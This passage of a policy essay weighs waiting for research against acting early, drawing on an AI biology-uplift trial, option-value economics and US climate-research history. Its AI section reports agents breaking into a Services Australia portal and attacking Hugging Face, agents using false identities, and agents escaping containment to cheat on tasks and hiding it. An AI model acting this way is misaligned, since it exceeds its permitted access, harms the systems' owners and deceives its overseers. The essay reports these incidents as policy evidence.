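The interval is so wide because hardly anyone finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, while experts and experienced forecasters surveyed for a companion study had predicted 12% and 27%. At the rates observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard calculation, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would need at least 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as this one had.

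The other results mostly favoured the group with AI. In the AI group, 68.8% of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without AI, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was larger and statistically significant. People with AI also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the four later tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21.

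Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that the success rate for a typical task of this kind was about 1.4 times as high with AI as without it, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. This is the best single estimate from the trial, but they chose this analysis after seeing the data, and the range includes no effect.

The participants' experience helps explain the modest benefit. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because it is easier to copy a hand movement from a video than from a paragraph. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for the assembly task. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

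#### What the trial is worth to each side

Supporters of research before action have good reason to like this trial. Hong and colleagues measured marginal risk directly, with internet access as the baseline, and found that written tests had exaggerated what beginners could do. A government that had set strict limits in early 2025 because of those tests would have overestimated the immediate danger. The trial also left out some obstacles a real attacker would face, such as getting materials and equipping a laboratory.

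People who want earlier measures can answer that the trial doesn't rule out a serious effect. Even a large increase in the success rate could have gone unnoticed, and a method that raised a rare success rate by 40% would matter if many people tried it. The participants also had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. A determined attacker would probably learn to use the models better.

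The researchers added new models during the experiment, GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the last session. By the time they published on 18 February 2026, Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google had released Gemini 3 Pro, neither of which had been available to participants. Hong and colleagues mention newer AI tools for biology that make fewer errors in DNA sequences, one of the weaknesses that had held their participants back. They warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published.

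Some of the trial's findings should remain useful after the models it tested are outdated. Beginners will still need practical skill, and researchers now know that written tests can be a poor measure of it. They also know that their sample was too small, which should improve the next trial. But several companies had to decide in 2025 whether to add safeguards to models that might help beginners, and this trial could not have settled that decision even if they had waited eight months for the results.

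### What happened when evidence came

In January 2025 Bengio and his co-authors described loss of control as a set of "hypothetical future scenarios" in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. They reported broad agreement that systems at the time could not do this. They also listed abilities that such a scenario would probably require, including gaining unauthorised access to computer systems and evading human oversight.

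By the time the second edition appeared, Bengio was telling Transformer that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". He was referring to deception and cheating, early signs of which had now been seen, mostly in tests. He and his colleagues still judged that AI systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control, although they no longer used the word "hypothetical" in their summary.

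Then AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, began to enter real systems without permission. Agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic attacked other organisations' computers, took over a German website and used false identities to mislead software developers, according to *Yoshua Bengio, unul dintre pionierii AI, compară momentul actual al inteligenței artificiale*, a DCNews summary of Guardian reporting. In September 2026 Bengio told governments in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* that agents had escaped their containment to cheat on tasks and had altered their answers to hide it. Two of the abilities on the 2025 list had now appeared outside the laboratory.

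#### Eighty-three days in Australia

In one of the best-documented cases, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching government spending on skin medicines in communities in the Australian state of Victoria. On 19 June 2026, after failing to get restricted data from another agency, it broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare, and retrieved public and non-public files. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that the prime minister gave the date as 18 June, which it still was in the United States.

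Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the rest from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November:

- **12 August:** By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the incident, after searching records of billions of test and training runs. This is 54 days after the breach.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public, 29 days later.
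- **11 September:** Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox.
- **15 September:** Services Australia confirms that its portal has a security flaw.
- **19 September:** The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute have now heard about it, nine days after the email.

OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had waited to contact those affected because "we wanted to understand more of the facts". This was a small-scale case of putting research before action, and Kwon conceded that waiting had been a mistake. He said the company had learned that it was better to share partial information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

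He also agreed that the breach might never have been discovered if OpenAI had not sent the email. For twelve weeks the government could truthfully have said it had no evidence of an AI agent breaking into its systems. OpenAI had that evidence in its records from the start, but its staff took almost eight weeks to find it. The company has since notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. The week before Kwon testified, it said it was spending over $500,000 a day on computing to search its records for more. No university or public agency could do that search without access to the records.

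Victims of an attack by AI agents sometimes know about it before the agents' developer does. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents only on 20 July, according to the technical report it published in August. An attack that disrupts a company's work is much easier to notice than the copying of a few files from a statistics website.

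#### Test failures or a warning

Sceptics can point out that many of these incidents happened during training or testing, with safeguards removed or test environments badly set up. Kwon called the Medicare breach "not super-sophisticated" and accidental. A human hacker could have used the same flaw, so fixing it would have protected the website from both people and AI. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, published in August 2026, suggested that the agents were mainly trying to find out how their test was scored. None of the incidents caused deaths or a permanent loss of control.

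Critics also suspect the companies' motives. Large AI firms have supported safety rules since the incidents, and DCNews reports the objection that such rules could raise costs and keep smaller competitors out. That objection doesn't cast doubt on the breach in Australia, especially since the company admitted it even though doing so hurt its reputation somewhat.

The sceptics are right that the incidents are weak evidence for the worst forecasts. An agent that breaks into a website to finish an assignment is very different from a system that nobody can stop, and a lawmaker who demands proof of mass casualties still has none. But the incidents are strong evidence that agents given ordinary tasks can enter other people's systems without being told to, and that their developers may take weeks to notice. In the Medicare case, this happened on a live government website whose security the agent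 had not been asked to test. This more modest claim is enough to justify reporting rules and better containment.

The incidents did little to show how likely a real loss of control is. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI researcher Cotra (2026) described the science of that risk as "nascent" at best, even after the summer's events. No settled method exists for measuring whether an AI system might undermine human control, and companies do not make standardised claims about the risk in a form that outsiders could check. A good score on a safety benchmark may only mean that the model was trained to do well on it. Cotra notes that many researchers and industry leaders now think the danger urgent enough to slow AI development. They based that judgement on incidents and rapid progress, without an agreed measure of the risk.

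Bengio expects governments to move quickly once they see the danger, as they did within weeks at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. But in 2020 doctors could count patients in their own hospitals, whereas governments rely on AI companies for information about the dangers of their systems. Forty-two members of the Royal Society warned in a letter to its president that by the time the scale of the AI problem is obvious to the public, there may be too little time to intervene.

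## Calculating what waiting is worth

Waiting for more research may save a government the cost of an unnecessary measure if the danger turns out to be small, but it may also allow some harm to become permanent if the danger is real. Economists have compared these possibilities since the 1970s, and anyone can do a simplified version of their calculation by hand.

### Where option value comes from

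In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a wild area that someone wants to develop. Nobody knows yet how much people will value the wilderness later. The government can preserve the area now and still allow building in ten years, but it can't bring the wilderness back once the area is developed. If the two choices look equally good on average, preservation is better, because the government can change its mind after learning more. This holds even if the government doesn't mind risk.

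Claude Henry reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974). He proved that planners who replace each uncertain quantity with its average will make irreversible decisions too often. His example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests.

The option value of waiting is the extra value of keeping a choice open. Arrow and Fisher called it quasi-option value, and the OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

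In the original examples, option value was a reason to delay development, because waiting left forests standing. People now sometimes cite it as a reason to leave an industry unregulated. But while a government waits to regulate carbon dioxide or AI, emissions and releases continue, so some of the irreversible action happens during the delay. Anyone who uses option value to argue for delaying regulation has to subtract the value of whatever options are permanently lost in the meantime.

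### A worked example

Suppose a measure costs $40 billion and would completely prevent a harm. There is a 30% chance that the danger is real, in which case the harm would be $200 billion. If nobody ever acts, the expected harm is 0.3 × $200 billion = $60 billion, so acting now is better than never acting.

The government could also wait for research. While it waits, 20% of any harm becomes permanent. This share is the lock-in. The research has a probability *q* of showing in time whether the danger is real, which leads to one of these results:

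- The research shows that the danger is real. The government pays 40 for the measure and suffers 40 of locked-in harm, or 80 in total.
- The research shows that there is no danger. The government pays nothing.
- The research gives no answer. The government still faces a 30% chance of harm. If it acts, it pays 40 plus an average of 0.3 × 40 = 12 in locked-in harm, or 52 in total. Doing nothing would cost 60, so it acts.

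When the research gives an answer, the average cost is 0.3 × 80 = 24. Therefore

cost of waiting = 24*q* + 52(1 − *q*) = 52 − 28*q*.

Acting now costs 40, so waiting is cheaper only if 28*q* is more than 12, or *q* is above about 0.43. With a 30% chance of an answer, waiting costs 43.6 and the government should act now. With a 70% chance, waiting costs 32.4 and the government should wait.

The 28 in the formula is the 70% chance that there is no danger, multiplied by the 40 the government would then save. It is the option value of waiting when research is certain to succeed. The 12 is the average harm that waiting locks in. The case for waiting is therefore strongest when the danger is probably small, the measure is expensive and the research will probably finish in time.

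The answer changes quickly with the lock-in:

| Share of harm locked in | Cost of waiting if research is certain to succeed | Chance of an answer needed for waiting to win |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 | Any chance at all |
| 10% | 18 | 21% |
| 20% | 24 | 43% |
| 30% | 30 | 64% |
| 40% | 36 | 83% |
| 50% | 42 | Waiting never wins |

Even poor research is worth waiting for when there is no lock-in, but perfect research comes too late when lock-in is 50%. In the last two rows, a government that waits and gets no answer does better not to act, because by then the measure would prevent too little harm to justify its cost of 40.

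A government can also pay to improve the research. Suppose a duty to report accidents costs 5 and raises the chance of an answer from 30% to 70%. Waiting then costs 5 + 52 − 28 × 0.7 = 37.4, down from 43.6 and less than acting now. The same reasoning supports the evidence-seeking policies that Casper and colleagues recommend. The benefit depends on the duty producing the right information. If it raised the chance of an answer only to 60%, waiting would cost 40.2, slightly more than acting now.

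The example also assumes that the measure will cost the same later. If rushing it later raised the cost from 40 to 80, waiting would be the better choice only if the research had at least an 83% chance of producing an answer. The example further assumes that the government will act on what it learns. If the government never does, waiting costs 60 however good the research is.

### Lock-in on both sides

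Money spent on preventing harm can also be hard to recover. An electricity company that closes a coal plant early and builds a wind farm can't get its money back if warming proves mild. Rules can become permanent too, because companies that have paid to comply want their competitors to pay as well, and officials may go on defending a threshold that no longer makes sense. The risk of this lock-in is a reason to wait, while the risk of accumulating permanent harm is a reason to act. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, included both risks in one theory. A government that expects to learn more may want to emit less today, in case the damage is permanent, or to invest less in pollution control, in case the investment is wasted.

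In the worked example, the government loses the whole 40 if the danger turns out not to be real. If it could instead stop the measure and recover half the cost, acting now would cost 40 − 14*q* on average, and waiting would be better only if *q*, the chance of an answer, was above 86%, instead of 43%. A measure that is easy to undo therefore needs less evidence than an equally expensive one that is hard to undo.

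#### The 1976 swine-flu vaccination

In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a flu virus that resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic. About 230 soldiers at the base had caught it. In March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole US population, and injections began in October. About 45 million people had received the vaccine by mid-December, when officials suspended the programme because some recipients had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. No pandemic came, and researchers later estimated that there was about one extra case of the syndrome for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 450 cases, some of them fatal.

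Ford had good reason to hurry. Flu can cross a country in weeks, and manufacturers needed months to make enough vaccine, so a government that waited for a second outbreak before ordering any might have been too late to prevent most of the deaths. But making a vaccine and injecting it are separate decisions. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who studied the programme for the federal health secretary in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), criticised officials for treating them as one. Officials could have stockpiled the vaccine and held off on injections, which can't be undone, at the risk of wasting some money if the virus disappeared.

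By October the case for injecting people had also weakened, because the southern hemisphere had gone through its winter without an outbreak of the virus. Officials had spent the months since March preparing, but they hadn't planned what to do if the news was reassuring. If they had stockpiled the vaccine instead, they would still have had to decide how many cases to wait for before using it, and a fast pandemic might have killed people before the injections took effect. That risk has to be weighed against the 450 people who became ill from injections against a virus that had already disappeared.

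### How economists timed emissions cuts

In the 1990s economists applied this reasoning to carbon dioxide. In *Buying Greenhouse Insurance* (1992), Manne and Richels used a computer model called Global 2100 to estimate what limiting emissions would cost each region. As their title suggests, early cuts can work like an insurance premium. A homeowner pays more for fire insurance than she can expect to get back on average, which may be sensible because a fire could ruin her. A government could likewise spend more on early cuts than the average outcome would justify, in order to avoid a disaster. In *The Greenhouse Debate* (1995), Manne and Richels described the task as finding a "sensible hedging strategy" that balances the risk of waiting against the risk of acting too soon.

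Hammitt, Lempert and Schlesinger (1992), in *A sequential-decision strategy for abating climate change*, compared two policies for 1992 to 2002. Countries could cut emissions moderately by saving energy, or aggressively by also switching fuels. After 2002, they would follow the cheapest path to a chosen limit on warming.

Whether moderate or aggressive cuts were the cheaper start depended on the warming limit and on climate sensitivity. Moderate cuts were cheaper for any limit above 2.1°C if sensitivity was 2.5°C, but only for limits above 2.9°C if it was 4.5°C. A government aiming to limit warming to 2.5°C would therefore have wanted to start moderately if sensitivity was low and aggressively if it was high. Hammitt and his co-authors didn't test doing nothing. Even under their moderate policy, countries would have begun saving energy at once while research continued.

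In *Global warming, let's take this decade to prepare* (1993), two of the three authors, Lempert and Hammitt, argued instead that research on cleaner technology, institutional reform and technical aid to developing countries mattered more in the near term than fixed emissions targets. Such preparation makes later cuts cheaper, so it lowers the cost of waiting as well as acting.

#### The dispute over a slow start

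The best-known argument for postponing emissions cuts came from Wigley, Richels and Edmonds (1996), in *Economic and Environmental Choices in the Stabilization of Atmospheric CO2 Concentrations*. The IPCC had drawn up paths for stabilising carbon dioxide at levels from 350 to 750 parts per million without checking whether they were economically realistic. Wigley and his co-authors drew new paths that let emissions keep rising at first and cut them more steeply later. One reason to wait is that power stations last for decades, and replacing one when it wears out is cheaper than scrapping it early. Another is that economists discount later costs. At a rate of 3% a year, a cost of 100 in twenty years counts as 55 today.

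Many readers took this as advice to do nothing, despite the authors' warnings, according to Lecocq, Hourcade and Ha Duong (1998). They replied that taking action is different from cutting emissions. A country that wants to cut emissions steeply in twenty years may have to start changing its investments now.

Wigley and his co-authors also assumed that the government knows its target from the start. Ha-Duong, Grubb and Hourcade (1997), in *Influence of socioeconomic inertia and uncertainty on optimal CO2-emission abatement*, asked what would happen if it didn't. In their model, the government seeks the cheapest way to keep carbon dioxide below a ceiling, and cuts cost more the deeper and faster they are. The energy system takes either 20 years to change, about the life of a typical power station or car fleet, or 50 years, which also allows for buildings, roads and the slow spread of new technology.

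| What the government knows about the ceiling | Best cut in emissions by 2020 |
|---|---|
| It is 450 parts per million | 19 to 24% |
| It is 550 parts per million | 3 to 7% |
| It is 450, 550 or 650, all equally likely, and the answer comes in 2020 | 9 to 14% |
| The same, but the answer comes in 2035 | 21% |

The cuts are measured against a future without climate policy, and the last row assumes a slow energy system and a 3% discount rate. Uncertainty about the ceiling roughly doubled or tripled the best early cut, although the average ceiling stayed at 550. A government that cut early would waste some money if the ceiling turned out to be 650, but one that waited would have to rebuild its energy system in a hurry if it turned out to be 450. With a known ceiling of 450 and a 3% discount rate, postponing all cuts from 1997 to 2020 raised the total cost by 70% if the energy system took 50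 years to change, and by 25% if it took 20. With a ceiling of 550, the same delay added no more than 10%.

The IPCC's 2001 *Working Group III* report identified a weakness in this reply. Ha-Duong and his co-authors assume that once the government has chosen a ceiling, it will meet it at any cost. If it could decide in 2020 that 450 ppm was too expensive, it would have less reason to keep that option open beforehand.

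Governments eventually agreed, in the Paris Agreement of 2015, to hold warming well below 2°C, which corresponds to about 440 parts per million if climate sensitivity is 3°C. That is slightly below the lowest ceiling in the model. Anyone who had planned for 550 parts per million in the 1990s would have prepared for a much easier task.

#### Why learning sometimes made no difference

In another 1996 paper, *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation*, Kolstad modelled an economy whose government is unsure how much damage warming will do and learns more over time. He found that a temporary carbon tax might be better than a permanent one, because it could leave the government more flexible. But the long life of carbon dioxide in the air hardly affected the best current policy.

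Webster (2000) explains this surprising result in *The Curious Role of “Learning” in Climate Policy*. Past emissions limit a later government only if it would want to remove carbon dioxide from the air, and the damage in Kolstad's model was never bad enough for that. The world has since moved closer to the situation Kolstad left out, since UNEP's latest path brings warming back to 1.5°C partly by removing carbon dioxide. Economists who have put both kinds of lock-in into one model still disagree about which has the larger effect.

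Webster then tested the usual argument for waiting, that a government which will know more later should do less now. He used a Massachusetts Institute of Technology model of the climate and economy, in which industrialised countries set one limit on emissions growth for 2010 to 2019 and another for the rest of the century. In one version, they learned exactly how bad the damage would be before they made the second decision. In the other, they learned nothing. The best first decision in both versions was to do nothing. Learning changed that decision only when Webster chose probabilities far from what experts believed.

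In Webster's mathematics, the prospect of learning affects today's choice only if that choice changes how much further cuts or further emissions will cost later. His model included little of this effect because it left out climate thresholds and the effect of early cuts on the price of clean technology. When he assumed that early cuts made later ones cheaper, the prospect of learning did change the best choice. Governments that expected to learn more should cut more now if expected damage was moderate with a small chance of severe damage, and less if expected damage was high with some chance that it would prove mild. Expecting to know more in ten years is therefore not enough to justify doing less today.

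#### Extreme outcomes

The value of waiting depends heavily on how bad the worst case could be. Economists often assumed that damage rises with the square of the warming. In one widely used version of that formula, 6°C of warming would reduce the world's output by about 8% and 12°C by about 26%. Weitzman, in *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages*, thought these losses far too small for temperatures at which much of the planet might be uninhabitable. He tried a formula in which 6°C would cut output by half and 12°C by 99%, and combined it with probability distributions that gave more weight to extreme warming. Under these assumptions, stricter limits on greenhouse gases became much more valuable as insurance.

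Weitzman had little evidence for his figures either, since nobody has observed an economy at 6°C of warming. But this supports his argument that economists had been relying on a convenient formula where they knew least. Pindyck (2020), who expects large uncertainty about the climate to persist, also thinks that the possibility of catastrophe justifies earlier and stronger cuts. Because this argument depends on unlikely outcomes, research on the most likely one would do little to change its conclusion.

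### The same variables for AI

No one has reliable values to put into the formula for advanced AI, but some of the variables are better known than others.

For light measures, cost is the easiest quantity to estimate, because a company can count the staff it needs to file reports or run a test. It is harder to estimate the value of medicines or software that a restriction would keep people from developing. The probability of harm is well established for break-ins by AI agents, which have happened, but remains disputed for mass-casualty weapons and loss of control.

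Lock-in depends on how a company releases a model. A company can change or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but not one whose weights it has published, so a government has more reason to act before publication than before a hosted release. That may not be enough reason to restrict publication, because outside researchers learn a lot from open models, and a restriction would also lower the chance that research finds an answer.

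Researchers can also estimate how likely a study is to give an answer. The 2025 biology trial, for example, had a roughly 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A call for more research on AI could include such an estimate, the date the result would be ready, and an argument that the result would still apply to the models in use by then.

#### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a difficulty that affects several of these variables. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he argued that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but don't yet know which changes it needs. By the time they know, industries and habits have grown up around it, and change is slow and expensive. His example was a British royal commission in the early 1900s that considered dust from unsealed roads the most serious problem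 with cars. The commission could have shaped the whole system of motoring at little expense, but it had no way to foresee traffic jams or smog.

In the worked example, a longer wait therefore raises both the chance of an answer and the share of the harm that is locked in. If a short wait gives a 30% chance of an answer and locks in 5% of the harm, the loss is 34.6. If a longer wait gives an 80% chance but locks in 30%, the loss is 35.6. The government is slightly worse off with the longer wait, even though the research is much more likely to produce an answer. Someone who asks for another year of study therefore has to compare what would be learned in that year with the harm that would become permanent.

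AI companies replace their models within months, so a flaw in one model may not last long. Hospitals, banks and government offices that reorganise their work around AI will change much more slowly. Collingridge advised preferring technologies and decisions that people can correct easily, and his advice applies to regulation too.

Despite the dilemma, late action can still work. Starting in 1987, governments agreed to phase out chlorofluorocarbons, which manufacturers had used for decades, and they succeeded partly because the industry found substitutes. People who care about flexibility should therefore want research on alternatives and safeguards as well as on the danger.

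### When the probability is in dispute

The worked example gives a clear answer because everyone in it accepts a 30% chance of harm. For advanced AI, people disagree about that number more than about anything else. The table shows the average cost of three policies under different estimates of the danger. The other assumptions are unchanged, including the 30% chance of getting an answer, which rises to 70% with a reporting duty.

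| | Danger 10% likely | Danger 30% likely | Danger 50% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Wait | 16.4 | 43.6 | 54 |
| Wait with a reporting duty | 16.6 | 37.4 | 51 |

Someone who believes 10% should wait, while someone who believes 50% should act now, because even research that was certain to succeed would only lower the cost of waiting to 40, the same as the cost of acting. They could agree on every other number and still recommend opposite policies. Webster likewise thought that people in the climate debate who argued about whether to wait for knowledge really disagreed about the likely damage and the cost of preventing it.

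The calculation can still show which disagreements matter. Without the reporting duty, waiting is cheaper than acting whenever the probability is below about 24%. People who estimate it at 5% and 20% don't need to resolve their disagreement before choosing a policy, because waiting is cheaper under both estimates. People who estimate it at 20% and 30% do, because their estimates favor different policies.

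Howard Kunreuther, of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, recommends looking for robust policies when there are no agreed probabilities, meaning ones that work tolerably well across the whole range. In the table, the reporting duty is the most robust choice. For the sceptic, it is only 0.2 worse than waiting without it, and it is never more than 11 worse than the best policy. Acting now can be 23.6 worse than the best policy, and waiting without the duty can be 14 worse. But someone who puts the probability at 50% would still be right to say that reporting is not enough.

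Even a search for robust policies requires someone to choose the range of probabilities. If a sceptic insists on including 0.1% and a pessimist insists on 90%, few policies will do well at both ends. Narayanan and Kapoor would object to all of these numbers, because there is no past record to check them against. People also disagree about how to put a number on the harm from an event that could kill a large part of humanity, and about whether an average is the right way to compare that harm with an ordinary cost. A government then has to decide openly how much it is willing to pay to avoid a disaster whose probability nobody can establish.

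## Whether the research is tied to a decision: US climate programmes from 1990 to 2008

In the worked example, a government that never acts on what it learns gains nothing by waiting, however good the research is. Before the research starts, a reader can ask what question it is meant to answer, when the answer is due and who must then make a decision. It takes longer to find out whether the people who commissioned it will accept a result they dislike. The United States has funded climate research under one law for more than 35 years, through presidents who wanted to cut emissions and others who didn't, so there is a long record to check.

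### The Global Change Research Act

As a candidate in 1988, George H. W. Bush promised to use the "White House effect" against the greenhouse effect. After Bush took office, his chief of staff, John Sununu, suppressed discussion of climate throughout the administration, according to the American Institute of Physics. Sununu, a former professor of mechanical engineering, had convinced himself that he could prove global warming was an illusion. At a November 1989 conference in Noordwijk, the Netherlands, American officials helped block a firm commitment by industrial countries to stabilise their emissions by 2000.

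President George H. W. Bush signed the Global Change Research Act on 16 November 1990. The act required a ten-year research programme, and officials had to revise its plan at least every three years. At least every four years, they had to send the president and Congress an assessment of the science, its uncertainties and the effects of climate change on farming, energy, water and health, with trends projected 25 to 100 years ahead. Congress wanted the research to provide "usable information on which to base policy decisions", as quoted in *Center for Biological Diversity v. Brennan* (2007), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

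Congress therefore set dates and named who would receive the results, but it didn't require them to respond. If an assessment found serious harm, nobody had to propose a limit on emissions or explain why none was needed. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Global Change Research Program (USGCRP)* (2025) likewise notes that the assessments do not direct agencies to take specific action. The programme's coordinators also had no authority over the budgets of the agencies that did the work.

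Funding more than doubled, from about $1.0 billion in 1990 to $2.3 billion in 2000, in 2023 dollars. The American Institute of Physics notes that some of the increase was relabelled existing spending. NASA accounted for 69% of the money in 2000, and much of its share went to observation satellites. Scientists needed the measurements, but a water manager can't determine from satellite data alone how large a reservoir to build.

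Officials often missed the dates Congress had set. The deadlines below are four years after the Act or after the previous assessment.

| National assessment | Due | Published |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1994 | 2000 |
| Second | 2004 | 2009 |
| Third | 2013 | 2014 |
| Fourth | 2018 | 2017 and 2018, in two volumes |
| Fifth | 2022 | 2023 |
| Sixth | 2027 | Not yet |

A missed deadline doesn't prove that a government is afraid of the findings. The Clinton administration favoured limits on emissions, yet it produced the first assessment six years late. The magazine Mother Jones criticised both that administration and its successor for the delays.

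### Ten years of research on acid rain

Congress had tried research with a fixed end date before. The Energy Security Act of 1980, which also ordered the Nierenberg study, set up the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP) to study acid rain for ten years. Acid rain forms when sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, mostly from power stations and vehicles, react in the air. NAPAP spent more than $500 million. For much of the programme, the Reagan administration opposed new limits on sulphur dioxide, saying the science needed more work.

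NAPAP's director published an interim assessment in 1987. Many scientists and Canadian officials complained that its summary played down the damage, and he resigned soon afterwards. His successor, James Mahoney, finished the final assessment in 1991, but Congress had already legislated. On 15 November 1990, the day before he signed the Global Change Research Act, Bush signed amendments to the Clean Air Act that required the country to cut annual sulphur dioxide emissions by 10 million tons from the 1980 level.

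The research was still useful. NAPAP's surveys showed that acid rain had damaged lakes, though fewer than many had feared, and its monitoring later helped officials see whether the cuts were working. But the end date had not committed anyone to a decision, and politicians acted once they had the votes. Edward Rubin, Lester Lave and Granger Morgan, of Carnegie Mellon University, warned in *Keeping Climate Research Relevant* (1991) that the new climate programme was heading for the same problem. The programme concentrated on natural science and did little work on the questions policymakers would have to answer.

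### The initiative of 2001 and the programme of 2002

Like his father, George W. Bush had promised in his campaign to act on greenhouse gases. His administration then started a research initiative and, eight months later, a research programme, and people often confuse the two.

- **13 March 2001:** Bush writes to four Republican senators that he will not limit carbon dioxide from power plants. He mentions the incomplete state of scientific knowledge and the lack of technology for capturing the gas.
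- **11 May 2001:** The White House asks the National Academy of Sciences which parts of climate science are most and least certain.
- **6 June 2001:** The Academy replies.
- **11 June 2001:** Bush announces the Climate Change Research Initiative, to study priority areas of uncertainty.
- **14 February 2002:** Bush sets a voluntary target for emissions. His administration combines the initiative with the research programme of 1990 under new management and calls the whole the Climate Change Science Program.

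For 2003 the White House requested $40 million for the initiative, out of about $1.7 billion for climate science. Most of the Climate Change Science Program's work was therefore research that agencies were already doing under the 1990 Act.

Bush had rejected a limit on power plant emissions two months before he asked the Academy about the science, so its answer can't have been his reason. In his speech of 11 June he accepted the Academy's view that human activity had caused much of the increase in greenhouse gases, but he said nobody knew how much of the warming was natural. The Academy had said that too, but only after concluding that people had probably caused most of the warming. The Academy's request for more research also had some effect, since the uncertainties it identified shaped research priorities in the following years, according to the National Academies.

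Bush also said no one could say with any certainty what level of warming was dangerous. The answer depends partly on how much harm a government is willing to accept, so no finding from the new initiative could have settled the question.

#### The 18% target

The target set in February 2002 was to cut emissions intensity, the amount of greenhouse gas emitted per dollar of economic output, by 18% in ten years. The administration expected intensity to fall by 14% without any new policy. With economic growth of 3% a year, or 34% over the decade, emissions would have risen by about 16% with no new policy and by about 10% even if the target had been met.

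The plan did include a review in 2012. If the country was not on track by then and "sound science" justified further action, the government would take additional measures, possibly including a market-based programme. This resembles a trigger, a finding fixed in advance that obliges someone to take a stated measure, but the administration never said what findings would justify action or who would judge them. The review was also due more than three years after a second Bush term would end. The economy grew much more slowly than 3% a year, partly because of the 2008 financial crisis, and the country met the target with emissions below their 2002 level.

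### What the programme set out to learn

Mahoney, who had finished the acid rain assessment, became the first director of the Climate Change Science Program. His staff published a draft strategic plan in November 2002 and the final version in July 2003, with five goals:

- to understand past and present climate, and the causes of the changes already observed
- to measure better the forces that change the climate, such as greenhouse gases and airborne particles
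- to reduce uncertainty in projections of future climate
- to understand how well ecosystems and societies could adapt
- to explore how people could use this knowledge to manage risks, and where its limits lay

All five are reasonable goals for science, but the planners didn't say how much uncertainty would be small enough, or name a choice that depended on the result. If they had written "estimate by 2006 whether delaying emissions cuts until 2015 would make a 2°C limit unattainable", someone could have checked in 2006 whether they had an answer and asked the president what he planned to do about it.

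At the administration's request, a National Research Council committee reviewed the plan twice. In February 2003 it found that the draft lacked most of the basic elements of a strategic plan, including a guiding vision, achievable goals, timetables and ways to measure progress. The planners accepted much of this criticism. A year later the committee called the final version much improved but doubted that the budget was large enough to carry it out. The American Institute of Physics describes budgets in these years as "flat at best".

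In September 2007 a third review, by another committee of the council, found good progress in basic climate science but slow progress in helping people to use it. The programme was spending only about $25 million to $30 million a year, less than 2% of its budget, on how climate change and human society affect each other. These were the questions a governor or farmer would most likely ask, and Rubin and his colleagues had said sixteen years earlier that the government was neglecting them.

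### Twenty-one reports and a court order

Mahoney's staff planned 21 synthesis and assessment reports on separate topics, to appear within about four years. By the time of the 2007 review they had finished two. Most of the rest appeared in 2008, and the last few came out in January 2009, in the final weeks of Bush's presidency, too late for his administration to act on them.

It also did not produce the national assessment due in November 2004. The American Institute of Physics reports that White House staff had suppressed the first assessment, published in 2000, and that government scientists were forbidden to refer to it. That assessment found that warming might bring some benefits but that most of its effects would be harmful from the start.

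In 2006 three environmental groups sued. They also complained that the research plan, last issued in July 2003, was overdue. The government's lawyers told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that the 21 reports would together serve as the assessment. They also argued that the groups had no right to sue, because the law let the public comment on a research plan only if officials produced one. Judge Saundra Armstrong pointed out that, by this reasoning, officials who never produced a plan would not have wronged anyone.

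Judge Armstrong of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on 21 August 2007 that Congress had left the administration no choice about the deadlines in the Global Change Research Act. In its final judgment, the court declared the government in violation of the Act and kept control of the case to enforce the order. Armstrong set a deadline of 31 May 2008 for the assessment, and the administration published one on 29 May. The Congressional Research Service doesn't count that document among the national assessments and lists the 2009 assessment as the second.

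ABC News' *Court Rebukes Bush Administration on Global Warming* quotes Kassie Siegel of the Center for Biological Diversity, the main plaintiff (*Court Rules Against Bush Administration in Global Warming Case*), accusing the administration of having "deep-sixed these reports". The lawsuit succeeded because the 1990 Act set a deadline for the reports. The judge could not have ordered the president to cut emissions, because the Act did not require him to.

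### Evidence of intent

Three sets of documents that bear on motives became public within a few years.

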